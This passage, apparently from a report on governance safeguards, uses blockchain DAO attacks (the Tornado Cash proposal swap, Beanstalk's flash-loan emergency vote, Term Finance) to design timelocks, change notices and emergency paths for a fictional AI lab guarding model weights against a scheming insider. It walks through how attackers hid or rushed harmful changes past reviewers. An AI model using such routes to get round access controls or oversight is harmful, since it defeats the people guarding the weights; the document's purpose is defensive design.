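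About half of the projects that could pause did so within a day, even though they only had to operate a switch they had built for the purpose. Thirty-six projects (41%) still hadn't paused after two days. Some of them may have seen no point because the attacker had already taken everything, so the figures don't show that all 36 were unable to react in time.

The same study found that 103 attacks, or 56%, in principle left defenders time to intervene. In these cases the attacker put a contract on the blockchain first and used it later, so anyone could have examined the code before the first harmful transaction. Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that could do so quickly enough. Similarly, people can see a change waiting in a timelock, but nothing has gone wrong yet to prompt them to examine it.

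More recent responses seem much faster. Elem and Talmon studied 52 interventions with verifiable timing, from a larger collection of incidents between 2016 and 2026. Small groups of keyholders contained the problem in a median of about 30 minutes, and councils with delegated emergency powers in about 60 to 90 minutes. When the community had to vote or agree on a change, the response took days or weeks. Gnosis Chain took about 30 days to change its rules and recover $9.4 million of frozen money.

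These times can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, because Elem and Talmon measure from when someone detects the problem, while Zhou and colleagues measure from when the incident begins. In March 2022, for example, attackers took $625 million from the Ronin Bridge, and nobody noticed for six days. A two-day objection period would have ended long before the defenders started to respond, and a fast emergency team would have made no difference. Elem and Talmon also chose well-documented cases, which may favour organised teams, and only five of the 52 cases involved a vote.

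Speed also doesn't guarantee success. In November 2025 Sonic Labs froze addresses belonging to a suspected attacker within two hours. The freeze blocked ordinary transfers, but the attacker could authorise transfers another way, from a different address, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. Across the sample, keyholders were faster than councils but less successful, with an average containment score of 38% against 54%. However, the councils handled only nine cases, which may have been easier or harder than the keyholders' cases.

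For the fictional lab, these figures suggest that two days would be plenty if the head of security already knew about a harmful change and could cancel it alone, but too short if stopping it required a board meeting or a vote. Most of the uncertainty is about how long it would take to notice a harmful change, which the faster figures don't include.

### Weighing the delay against the cost of waiting

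A longer delay gives objectors a better chance but makes honest people wait longer, and the lab has to weigh one against the other. In an invented example, the expected loss from abuse is 10 units a year if nobody ever stops it. Each day of delay costs the lab 0.5 units a year in lost work. The chance of stopping an abuse in time is 20% with a one-day delay, 60% with three days, 90% with seven and 95% with fourteen. The yearly cost is then:

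```
total cost = 10 × (1 − chance of stopping the abuse)
             + 0.5 × days of delay
```

| Delay | Chance of stopping the abuse | Loss that remains | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20% | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 days | 60% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 days | 90% | 1.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 14 days | 95% | 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Of the four delays, seven days gives the lowest total of loss and waiting. Going from three days to seven prevents 3 more units of loss and adds 2 units of waiting. Going from seven to fourteen prevents only another 0.5 units of loss and adds 3.5 units of waiting.

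The best delay depends heavily on the assumptions. If the objectors are slower, so that their chances are 5%, 15%, 40% and 90%, fourteen days is best. If waiting does twice as much harm, three days is best. If the expected loss is ten times as large, fourteen days is best again, because the last few percentage points now justify the longer wait.

| Delay | Original assumptions | Slower response | Waiting costs 1 unit a day | Expected loss of 100 units |
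|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 day | 8.5 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 80.5 |
| 3 days | 5.5 | 10.0 | **7.0** | 41.5 |
| 7 days | **4.5** | 9.5 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| 14 days | 7.5 | **8.0** | 14.5 | **12.0** |

In the slower case, delays of one and three days are as bad overall as no delay, because they make everyone wait but rarely leave enough time to stop a change. A lab that can't accept a delay long enough for its objectors to respond would do better to help them respond faster first.

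The calculation is weak because nobody has measured its inputs, the chances of stopping a malicious policy change at an AI company with a delay of three days or seven. An insider may also choose a week when the head of security is on holiday, which makes the chance lower than the lab estimated from ordinary weeks. However, a delay may also deter some people from trying.

The expected loss is hard to estimate for a different reason: most of it may come from a few rare incidents. Elem and Talmon found that, of 601 blockchain exploits that an intervention might have addressed, fewer than 50 accounted for about 80% of the losses. If abuse at a lab follows a similar pattern, an average loss of 10 units a year might mean a 1% chance each year of losing 1,000. The lab could then go many years without a loss and still learn very little about whether its estimate was right.

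Elem and Talmon also give a cost formula for choosing who should hold emergency powers. It adds the standing cost of concentrating power, the disruption an intervention causes, and the damage per hour multiplied by the hours taken to respond. Every hour saved helps in their formula because the attack is already under way. With a timelock, the harm can't begin until the wait ends, but it may then be complete within minutes. Cancelling on day six therefore works as well as cancelling on day two, but cancelling on day eight, after the wait has ended, may be useless. They also warn that some of their quantities are aids to structured thinking rather than things a designer can measure with confidence, and the same caution applies to the figures here.

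The calculation still helps to compare kinds of change. Copying the weights to another company's servers is rare and impossible to undo, so a long wait causes little disruption and may prevent great harm. Giving a new employee ordinary access happens every week and matters less while two approvals are still required. A delay can also start short and grow if people object, as it does at Lido, a service for holders of ether.

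When changes have different delays, removing someone who can cancel them has to take at least as long as the longest of those delays. If only the head of security could cancel changes, and removing him took seven days while permission to copy the weights took fourteen, the director could schedule both at once and nobody could cancel the permission during the second week.

The table below applies these rules to the fictional lab. The lengths are illustrative, and urgent fixes would need an emergency path.

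| Type of change | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a person's permission to read or copy the weights | None | A stolen account must stop working at once; any power to approve, inspect or cancel falls under a separate rule |
| Require a third approval to read the weights | None | Nobody gains access, and the lab can drop the requirement later |
| Give a named employee ordinary access, with two approvals still required | 3 days | The change is frequent, so waiting is expensive, and two other people must still approve each use |
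| Let a team read the weights with one approval instead of two | 7 days | One dishonest approver would be enough |
| Add a person to a team that already has easier access | 7 days | It has the same effect as loosening the rule for that person |
| Appoint a new approver | 7 days | Otherwise it would be a quicker route to the weights than changing the number of approvals |
| Allow copying of the weights to servers outside the lab | 14 days | Nobody can reliably recover a copy |
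| Replace the software that checks access or enforces the delays | 14 days | New software could ignore every other rule in this table |
| Remove someone's power to approve, inspect or cancel | 14 days | The person may be needed to stop another change that is already waiting |
| Shorten a delay | The delay being shortened | A quicker route would cancel out the longer delay |
| Lengthen a delay | 7 days | Someone could use a very long delay to block necessary changes |
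| Make a change that fits more than one row | The longest delay that applies | The proposer can split it if one part is urgent |
| Make a change that fits no row | 14 days | The proposer gains nothing by describing it vaguely |

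## Announcing a change so that others understand it

Fourteen days' warning doesn't help if nobody reads the notice, or if the people who read it wrongly think the change is harmless. Blockchain attackers have profited from both mistakes.

### Tornado Cash in 2023: the code changed after the vote

Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum, a service that lets people deposit cryptocurrency from one address and withdraw it at another with no traceable link between the two. Holders of its governance token, TORN, vote on changes. Each proposal is a small smart contract. Voters approve the contract at a particular address, and the governance system then runs the code at that address, giving it the governance system's own powers.

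In May 2023 an attacker proposed that Tornado Cash penalise certain relayers (intermediaries who submit users' withdrawals) for cheating. According to Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance*, the attacker claimed that the proposal used the same logic as an earlier one, but the new contract contained an extra function that let its creator delete the contract. The blog post *tornado cash goveranance takeover* (2023) adds that the attacker named this function "emergencyStop" to hide its purpose.

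The holders approved the proposal. On 20 May the attacker deleted the approved contract, put a different one at the same address and executed that instead.

This should have been impossible, because Ethereum normally computes a new contract's address from its creator's address and a counter that goes up with every contract the creator makes. The attacker got round the counter by having an intermediate contract create the proposal. The intermediate contract's own address depended only on its creator, its code and a number the attacker had chosen, so the attacker could delete it and recreate it at the same address with its counter reset. The next contract it made then landed at the address the voters had approved. (Ethereum restricted self-deletion in 2024, which closes off this particular method.)

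The replacement code credited 10,000 TORN to each account in a group the attacker had prepared. This gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, and with them control of the governance system.

Some of this was visible beforehand. About a week earlier, people noticed someone creating many accounts and locking zero TORN in each, but they dismissed it as a failed attack when nothing followed. While voting was open, anyone could read the proposal's code, including the function that could delete it, and see the unusual way the attacker had created the proposal. But in what Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* calls "effectively a bait and switch", the attacker waited until after the vote to put in place the code that eventually ran, so nobody could read it before then.

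A careful reader could therefore have discovered that the proposal was replaceable, which was reason enough to reject it, but not what would replace it. OpenZeppelin (2023) similarly advised reviewers to check seemingly benign proposals for self-deletion, especially those created by another contract. Few voters could have done that themselves. Another blog post, *be careful what you vote for* (2023), compares them to Californians voting on a ballot proposition, who read a written description but are really voting on a change to the law. Both law and code are hard to interpret, even for someone who reads every line.

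Holders recovered control only because the attacker later proposed to return it. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023), the proposal passed with 517,000 votes in favour and none against. By then the attacker had sold most of the stolen tokens, for about $750,000 by OpenZeppelin's figure. Fortune's *hacker drained 1 million dollars from tornado cash governance system* (2023) put the loss at more than $1 million.

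At the fictional lab, the timelock's hash prevents a direct copy of this trick. But the director could propose that the night team follow "the rules in the operations handbook" and then edit the handbook after the objection period. The hash doesn't cover the handbook, just as it doesn't cover the night team's membership list, so the notice should contain the rules themselves.

### Tornado Cash in 2026: reviewers sounded the alarm

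In June 2026, researchers at L2BEAT flagged another Tornado Cash proposal, which claimed to set new fees and introduce a "dynamic deflationary economic model". According to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*, the first warning sign was that the proposal pointed to an unverified contract, meaning its author had not published readable source code that others could match to the program on the blockchain. The researchers called this very unusual for Tornado Cash and a clear sign of malice. The proposer's address had also received its money only four days earlier, through a privacy service.

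Pascal Caversaccio, a researcher at the Security Alliance, then analysed the code and said he believed it would replace the address of the governance system, which held $23 million in TORN, with one the attacker controlled. The two Ethereum addresses, each 42 characters long, had the same first 15 characters. People often compare only the beginning of an address, so a voter who saw the old and new ones side by side could have thought nothing had changed. Caversaccio urged holders to reject the proposal.

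Protos published its report while holders could still act, so the case is evidence of early detection but not of a defeated attack. The 2023 proposal came with readable code and a familiar purpose, and the voters accepted it. In 2026 the reviewers became suspicious before they had fully understood the code, because of who had sent the proposal and what was missing from it. They also asked other specialists for help, which ordinary voters had little means of doing.

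### Term Finance: six days in public

On 23 August 2026 an attacker took about $8.5 million from the vaults of Term Finance, a lending platform on Ethereum built by Term Labs. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) notes that Term's documentation described a seven-day timelock, during which depositors could veto a change. When The Block reported the theft, Term Labs had not explained why these protections failed.

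For six days, anyone could have read the attacker's main proposal on the blockchain, but nobody cast a veto. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, reconstructed the attack from the blockchain's records within hours. The attacker created the proposal at 05:25 UTC on 17 August, voting closed at 06:25 on 23 August, and the attacker executed the proposal twelve seconds later.

The proposal's description was the standard text from four earlier proposals. It said only that the vault's curator, the firm that decides where depositors' money goes, wanted to change some parameters. But the first of the proposal's 17 actions set the seven-day wait after the vote to zero, and the address of the contract that would receive the money appeared six times in the list. The four earlier proposals had all come from the same address, while this one came from a contract created only minutes before.

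On 21 August the attacker created five more proposals, aimed at vaults holding the digital dollar USDC. They were open for 49 hours and still went through, although their title was three dots and their descriptions were blank.

It is less clear whether more readers would have prevented the loss. Sawinyh describes a system in which a change took effect unless vetoed. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) reports instead that the proposal needed a majority of the votes cast, which the attacker supplied. Depositors could vote only if they had converted their vault shares into a separate voting token, and almost none had. The attacker paid half an ether for a stake that made up 0.017% of the vault's shares but about 91% of its voting tokens.

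If BlockSec is right, the depositors' position was worse than it looked. The contract counted only the voting tokens that existed when the proposal was created, so a depositor who read it an hour later could no longer acquire votes that counted. The description also told people to "Vote YES to VETO", but BlockSec says a yes vote helped the proposal pass, so a depositor who followed the instructions would have voted for the theft. BlockSec adds that nobody could cancel the proposal. Depositors who understood the proposal might still have withdrawn their money, and six days was a reasonable time to do that.

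### Why open publication attracts so few readers

Even an obvious notice can go unread. On 30 June 2026 someone submitted a proposal to the DAO behind BONK, a joke cryptocurrency. According to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*, it promised a new model of governance but contained only two actions, one to add descriptive data and one to send 4.4 trillion BONK, worth more than $21 million, to an address. The proposal was open to voters for about a week. One account bought and borrowed enough tokens to reach the required turnout and voted on the last day. Only six others voted, and the money moved as soon as voting ended.

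Some attackers check whether anyone is paying attention. Feichtinger and colleagues describe an October 2023 attack on Synthetify, a trading project whose DAO had been inactive for months. They report that the attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then submitted a proposal containing code to withdraw the DAO's funds, and nobody opposed it during its seven-day voting period.

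Participation in DAO votes is usually low. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, an average of only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. A small holder gains little from spending an hour reading code and can hope that somebody else will do it. Staff at an AI lab have more at stake in their employer's rules than most token holders have in a DAO, but they may also assume that someone else, such as the security team, has read the notice.

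Attacks are easier to catch when someone is assigned to watch for them. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that its monitoring systems had found a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. According to *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026), fewer than 48 hours remained before the proposal could take effect, and Binance helped to neutralise it. This is Binance's account of its own success, but it also shows how narrow the margin can be, since the alarm would have come too late if the process had been two days shorter.

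### What a notice must contain

The director's proposal could go out under the title "Night team: streamlined approvals". That would be accurate and would give colleagues little reason to read further. A more useful notice would look like this:

```
ACCESS POLICY CHANGE 41: LOOSENING

Exact change:  Reading the weights of the newest model.
               Approvals required for the night team:
               old value 2, new value 1.
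Who gains:     Six engineers, named below, can each read the
               weights with one approval. Any of nine approvers,
               including the director, can give it alone.
Who loses:     No one loses access. A second approver can no
               longer refuse a request.
Proposer:      The director
Approved by:   The director and the head of infrastructure
Can start:     Monday 12 October, 15:00
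Lapses:        Thursday 15 October, 15:00
Summary by:    The security team
Sent to:       The head of security, two named researchers and
               the secretary of the board's safety committee
```

The description of the exact change has to include both the old and the new values, and software should mark every difference between them. People are bad at this kind of comparison, and whoever wrote the 2026 Tornado Cash proposal seems to have known that.

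The statement of who gains what matters most to a reader in a hurry. The lab can produce a first draft from the lists it already uses to tell a loosening from a tightening:

```
who gains  =  entries in permitted(new) but not in permitted(old)
who loses  =  entries in permitted(old) but not in permitted(new)
```

For the night team, the first list would contain six entries, one for each engineer. A change to a large group might produce thousands, so someone still has to summarise them, and it should not be the proposer. The misleading descriptions at Tornado Cash, Term Finance and Beanstalk all came from the people who stood to gain. At Beanstalk, the attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, and it was visible for a day.

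A summary can also be wrong by accident. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a fault in Tally, a website many people use to vote in DAOs. From April to August 2021, it recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favour. Users didn't notice because the transaction they signed was hard to read. At the lab, at least one reader should compare the summary with the exact change, using software that the proposer's team does not maintain.

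If the notice names the proposer, readers can ask whether she usually proposes such changes and whether she benefits from this one. Asking this could have exposed the Term Finance proposal without anyone analyzing its code. The notice should also name the approvers, since a colleague may know that one of them reports to the director.

Readers need the start time to decide what to deal with first. The objection period should begin only once the alert has gone out. Otherwise the director could file the change on a Friday evening and have the alert sent on Monday, when a three-day delay would be almost over.

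The alert should go to named people, each of whom confirms having read it. If the lab waited for every confirmation, one person on holiday could hold up all changes. It could instead require two of four readers to confirm before the objection period starts, and give each reader a deputy. Because a confirmation proves only that someone clicked a button, the lab can also test whether people are reading the alerts. The Synthetify attacker did this by sending harmless proposals. A few times a year, the security team could insert an invented, clearly dangerous change and record how long it takes for someone to object. The lab could then use a measured time to notice when estimating how long the delay should be, replacing the least certain part of that estimate.

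If the named readers receive forty notices a week about new employees, they will stop reading the notices. Routine changes can go into a weekly list, with individual alerts for changes that must wait seven days or more. The security team should also watch for a sudden increase in proposals, because someone could be trying to hide one among the others.

### When the notice itself is sensitive

A DAO can publish everything because its rules are public anyway, but an AI lab has good reasons not to. A thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, could learn from the specimen notice whom to bribe or hack. The notice identifies the six engineers who will soon need only one approval, shows that the director is one of the people who can give it, and includes the day the protection weakens.

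Some details help a thief more than others. Knowing that two people must approve each request helps little, since the thief still has to win over or impersonate both. Knowing their names helps much more, as does knowing where the servers are and when few staff are on duty. The lab could publish the rule and keep the names confidential. But that isn't enough when the names themselves are cause for suspicion, for example because every new approver reports to the director, so someone outside the director's control has to see the full announcement.

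The lab can also add a long random number to the confidential text and publish a hash of the result. If a dispute arises a year later, the lab shows the text and the number to an investigator, who recomputes the hash to confirm that nobody has altered them. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely versions of a short rule and hash each one until one matched. Publishing the hash prevents the lab from altering the text undetected, but the public cannot recover the text from the hash and so cannot object to what it says.

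The lab therefore has to choose who reads the full notice, and each possible audience has a weakness.

| Who receives the full notice | What this adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Many readers, some of whom know why the rule exists and whether the reason for changing it is true | Secrecy, because one dishonest or careless employee is enough to leak it; each reader may also leave the objection to others |
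| A board committee | Few leaks, and authority over the executives | Knowledge of daily work, and speed if the committee meets every few months; members may rely on the director to explain the change |
| An outside evaluator | Technical skill, and a career that does not depend on the director | Familiarity with the teams and people involved; the lab may also be paying the evaluator and able to end the contract |
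| A regulator | Independence from the company, and legal powers | Speed and attention to detail, if a few officials cover many companies; the regulator's files also become a target for spies |

Sending the details to a regulator also carries a risk. A government may itself want control of a powerful model, and a file of every lab's access rules would show its officials whom to pressure. If the details go only to company insiders, the director may have influence over all of them.

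A mixed arrangement has smaller drawbacks. The full notice could go to a few employees who understand the access system, one member of the board committee and an outside evaluator. All other staff would get a version with the rule, the number of people who gain access, the proposer's name and the start time, but no other names. The engineer who knows that the night team has never had trouble finding a second approver could then object without learning who the approvers are. The regulator could receive the hash at once and the full text on request. The director would have to deceive people in several different positions, though there would also be a few more copies that someone could steal.

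### What notice companies owe today

Current rules mainly cover broad safety policies rather than the settings that control who can open a file. They also generally allow a company to announce a change as it happens or afterwards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. In the versions in force during 2025, Anthropic promised to update the public text before a change took effect and to keep a log of the differences. These versions set no minimum notice period, so publishing an hour ahead would have kept the promise. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI does not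 promise the public advance notice in the framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the change can take effect before publication. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's approach and also lets developers publish a modification after making it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

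The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework and of each update within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can read details the public can't, but companies don't have to wait for a reply before they act.

The director's proposal would probably escape all of these duties. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how a developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by insiders. But a framework might say only that "authorised staff must approve access to the weights". That would be true whether the lab required one approval or two, so the lab would have no modification to publish. If the framework specified two approvals, the lab would have to decide whether an exception for six engineers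 was material, and the director might take part in that decision. SB 53 also lets developers redact details for reasons such as cybersecurity, if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could read that text later, but by then it would be too late to object.

### The change to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone made an unannounced change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before it answers users. The change affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and xAI had to explain why. It said that the change was unauthorised and violated company policy, and that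 the person responsible had circumvented the usual review of prompt changes.

xAI announced three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could examine every change. It would add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

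The second remedy addresses the actual failure most directly, because a notice procedure is useless if an employee can change the live system without following it. Publishing the prompts lets many more people read them, but xAI did not commit to a waiting period, so a new prompt can be in use before anyone outside has read it. The monitoring team starts work only after something has gone wrong.

That may be acceptable for a chatbot's prompt. Users noticed Grok's strange replies within hours, and xAI could restore the old instructions. But if the director's change takes effect, users of the lab's models won't notice anything odd, and the lab's log will show only permitted reads.

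## Allowing urgent changes without opening a way round the delay

At the fictional lab, new software for checking access requests has to wait fourteen days. If an intruder finds a fault in the current software, the lab might write a repair the same afternoon but would have to leave the fault in place for two weeks. A lab with long delays will therefore want an emergency path, which lets some changes take effect before the normal delay ends. But someone who wants to avoid the delay could use the emergency path too, as an attacker did at Beanstalk in April 2022.

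### Beanstalk's two routes

Beanstalk ran a digital currency on Ethereum called the Bean, which it tried to keep at one dollar. Anyone who deposited Beans or certain related tokens immediately received Stalk, which gave them votes. A proposal could take effect through either of two functions in Beanstalk's program, commit and emergencyCommit. In *Hack Analysis*, the pseudonymous security reviewer gmhacker.eth reproduces the conditions for each.

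| Condition | commit (the normal route) | emergencyCommit |
|---|---|---|
| State of the vote | Closed | Still open |
| Minimum age of the proposal | The full voting period | 24 hours |
| Support needed | A majority | Two thirds |
| Votes from a deposit made seconds before execution | Don't count, because voting is over | Count in full |

The emergencyCommit function didn't check whether there was an emergency. Any proposal could use it, so the only protections were the minimum age and the higher threshold.

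### The attack of 16–17 April 2022

The attacker first deposited about 212,000 Beans, enough to get the 0.1% of all Stalk needed to make a proposal. On 16 April the attacker submitted two proposals, one to send $250,000 in Beans to Ukraine's official donation address and one to give the attacker Beanstalk's assets. The harmful proposal would make Beanstalk run the program at a particular address. That address was still empty, as Stephens points out in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, so nobody could have read the code during the day's notice.

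The attack came at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April, according to *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by Beanstalk Farms, the project's development team. The attacker took out flash loans of just over $1 billion, exchanged the money for tokens that Beanstalk accepted, and deposited them. This gave the attacker at least two thirds of the votes (the founders said 67%, while Stephens puts it at about 79%). The attacker then called emergencyCommit, received the assets and repaid the loans, all in one transaction. A flash loan must be repaid in the same transaction it is taken out in, so the attack was possible only because a proposal could also be approved and run within a single transaction.

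Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, attributes the larger figure to the blockchain analytics company PeckShield. Beanstalk's founders explained in a town hall on the day of the attack that the $76 million covered only the other currencies taken, while the total also counted the Beans. About 108 million Beans existed before the attack. Valued at a dollar each and added to the $76 million, they come to $184 million, close to PeckShield's estimate. Stephens instead attributes the gap to loan repayments, fees and trading losses, but the repayments can't explain it because the attacker had borrowed that money minutes or seconds earlier. The price of a Bean fell to about 6.5 cents, so holders lost a great deal of money that the attacker did not gain.

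### Who saw the proposal and who had warned of the risk

The founders saw both proposals before the attack. They told the town hall that these were the first proposals the development team hadn't known about in advance, and that they had found them strange. But the proposals looked like one donation to Ukraine submitted twice, and the founders believed their voting system was secure. After the theft, they used their powers as owners of the contract to pause Beanstalk and remove its voting system. They could have done this at any time during the preceding day if they had understood what the proposals were.

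Users had raised the risk earlier. The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* reports that on 12 February someone called Mr Mochi wrote in Beanstalk's chat that "the current rule-set does not account for flash loan governance attacks". Mr Mochi also asked whether an emergency body could block an attack. The founders' account replied that such manipulation wasn't a concern until Stalk was "liquid", meaning easy to buy and sell. The founders had overlooked that an attacker could borrow the assets that produced Stalk. On 12 April, five days before the attack, someone asked in a public question session why flash loans weren't a threat, and a founder answered only about their use to manipulate prices.

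This makes it hard to accept Beanstalk Farms' description of the weakness as "previously-unknown". The founders did explain that nobody had used it sooner because, until the week before the attack, the markets where people traded Beans had been too small for anyone to collect two thirds of the votes in one transaction. The rule had been in the program, unchanged, since launch, but it became dangerous as those markets grew.

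Beanstalk had also paid for an audit. According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the auditor, Omniscia, indicated that the attacked code differed from the version it had examined, but the founders disputed this and said emergencyCommit had been in the audited version. If the founders are right, an independent expert read the rule and missed the same danger.

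### Why the wait must start at approval

Beanstalk did have a 24-hour wait, but it started when someone made a proposal. No time passed between approval and execution:

```
Beanstalk's rule:   run if  now >= proposed_at + 24 hours
                       and  support now >= two thirds

A timelock's rule:  run if  now >= approved_at + 24 hours
```

People who see a proposal know what someone wants to do, but they don't know it will happen until it is approved. During the 24 hours at Beanstalk, the attacker had a tiny share of the votes, so even someone who distrusted the proposal could reasonably expect it to fail. By the time it had enough votes to pass, the theft was already under way.

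The fictional lab could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its seven-day objection period ran from the director's proposal instead of from the second approver's signature. The director could submit the night-team change on a Monday and tell any colleague who asked that it was only an idea nobody had agreed to. The following Monday, her loyal subordinate could sign at 14:59 and the engineer on duty could start the update at 15:00. She could also keep a dozen old proposals in reserve and have one approved whenever it suited her. The lab should therefore start the objection period at approval or publication, whichever comes later.

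In its own summary of the attack, quoted by The Paypers, Beanstalk blamed a different fault, the lack of a measure of support that could resist flash loans. The usual remedy is a snapshot, which counts only the votes people held at a fixed earlier moment. A snapshot taken before the attacker borrowed the money would have defeated this attack. With a wait after approval, the attacker could still have won the vote with borrowed money, but the founders would have had a day to react to an approved proposal backed by a billion dollars that had appeared and vanished within seconds. They could have paused Beanstalk even if they still couldn't read the code.

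### Maker in 2020 and Token of Power in 2026

Maker, a lending platform on Ethereum, added a delay before anyone exploited a similar weakness. People voted by locking up Maker's governance token, MKR, in support of a contract, and the winning contract took control of the system. Maker already had a timelock to delay a newly elected contract, but in early February 2020 it was set to zero. In *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues (2020) calculated that an attacker with about 50,000 MKR, worth $27.5 million, could at times have taken control of collateral worth about $470 million. Borrowing the tokens through flash loans would have reduced the cost of the attack to about $15 in fees, but the lending pools weren't yet large enough to supply them.

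A blog post had described the basic idea of the theft in late 2019. Soon afterwards, one holder locked up about 66,000 MKR behind the current contract, possibly to protect it, and withdrew the tokens about a month later. Gudgeon and colleagues note that this holder had more than enough votes to carry out the theft alone. The researchers contacted Maker on 7 February and reported the flash-loan version on 18 February. Three days later, Maker announced a 24-hour delay.

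Maker's delay starts when a contract wins the vote, so an attacker can't use borrowed tokens to win and take the money in the same transaction. Token holders still have to organise a response during the delay. One response, emergency shutdown, required 50,000 MKR, about as many tokens as an attacker needed.

In 2020, before Beanstalk launched, Gudgeon and colleagues described in detail how an attacker could take over Maker with a flash loan, including the steps and the cost. Stephens nevertheless describes such takeovers as largely undocumented at the time of Beanstalk's launch. Beanstalk's founders could have learned from the 2020 account, although Maker's voting system differed from theirs and nobody had carried out the attack on Maker.

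Token of Power, a small trade-settlement project on Ethereum, had no timelock. Crowdfund Insider's *Tornado Cash on Ethereum* reports that on 9 June 2026 an attacker withdrew about 664 ether from the mixer Tornado Cash to buy a controlling share of the project's 16,384 tokens. The attacker then made a proposal, voted for it and executed it within one block. Bitcoinist, citing an analysis by the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, reports that the proposal created 10 billion new tokens. The attacker exchanged them for ether worth about $1.58 million.

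This attacker bought the votes instead of borrowing them for one transaction. A snapshot taken when the proposal was made would have counted those votes if they were bought beforehand. A project that fixed only the way Beanstalk counted votes would still be open to an attack like this one, so it would also need a delay after approval.

The security firm Blockaid counted at least seven takeovers of blockchain voting systems between 9 June and 6 August 2026. It lists the lack of a timelock between passing and executing a proposal among the causes. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, but other reports of two of them, the BONK and Token of Power thefts, also describe immediate execution. In a third, at a project called Unicly, the attacker borrowed the votes for a single block, as the Beanstalk attacker had four years earlier.

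Beanstalk's later rules count only the Stalk that a voter had when voting began and still holds, so borrowed votes no longer work. A proposal with two thirds of the votes can still take effect after 24 hours instead of the usual seven days. The main new protection is a nine-member multisig. Its members review the code during the vote, and five must sign to carry out a change. They can refuse a proposal if its code doesn't match its description. However, holders who lose a vote still have no guaranteed time to exit.

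### What delays cost when something needs repair

A delay also holds up repairs. Any change to Compound takes at least a week. If a faulty update caused it to pay users too much, it would keep overpaying them for at least that long while a correction went through the same process.

Publishing a repair before it takes effect can help attackers. The notice has to describe the change exactly, so a skilled reader can work out which fault it fixes. At the fictional lab, a fourteen-day notice of a repair to the access software would give an intruder fourteen days to use the fault.

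Circumstances can also change between a proposal and its execution. In January 2026, the DAO behind ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses, approved a payment that it couldn't carry out. ENS had enough of the digital dollar USDC when the proposal was made, but an automatic transfer then moved about 616,000 USDC elsewhere. When the payment was ready, it needed 959,000 USDC and the timelock held only about 505,000. ENS warned that payments to its service providers might run out and that routine business would need further rounds of voting. The timelock was only partly responsible, because the vote also took time.

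ENS could deal with its problem by approving another transaction, whereas Beanstalk couldn't recover the stolen money, which favours a delay for ordinary changes. But leaving a security fault open for two weeks could also let someone copy the weights, so a lab needs a way to block the fault immediately without letting an insider use it to gain access.

### Limiting what an emergency path can do

The safest emergency power is one that can only stop things. At the fictional lab, pausing all reading of the weights tightens access, so it can take effect immediately. The lab can then repair the fault while nobody can exploit it. But someone has to notice the attack and trigger the pause, which many of the blockchain projects in Zhou and colleagues' study didn't do within two days. A pause also stops useful work, including the researchers' tests for tampering.

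Beanstalk gave a power of this kind to an outside monitoring company, Hypernative. Under Beanstalk's *BCM Process*, Hypernative can remove functions from the program when it detects an attack, but the program prevents it from adding or replacing any. A thief who stole Hypernative's key could shut Beanstalk down but couldn't use that power to install a function that handed over the assets. Under the multisig's rules, it may act without a vote only against bugs and security vulnerabilities, never because of Beanstalk's economic health, and should remove functions when a serious fault needs a large repair. But the program doesn't enforce these rules, so any five signers could make whatever change they liked.

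A time limit can prevent a temporary exception from becoming permanent. The lab might let investigators read certain files for 48 hours, after which the permission ends unless someone renews it. This works well when most of the risk comes from prolonged access, but it doesn't make copying the weights safe, because the copy remains after the permission ends. Renewals also need a limit, or the director could extend the exception indefinitely by renewing it every two days.

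The emergency power can expire too. ENS's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* describes a group with power to cancel malicious proposals for two years. A week after that term ends, anyone can permanently disable the power. The group has to ask the DAO for an extension, so the power doesn't continue just because everyone has forgotten about it.

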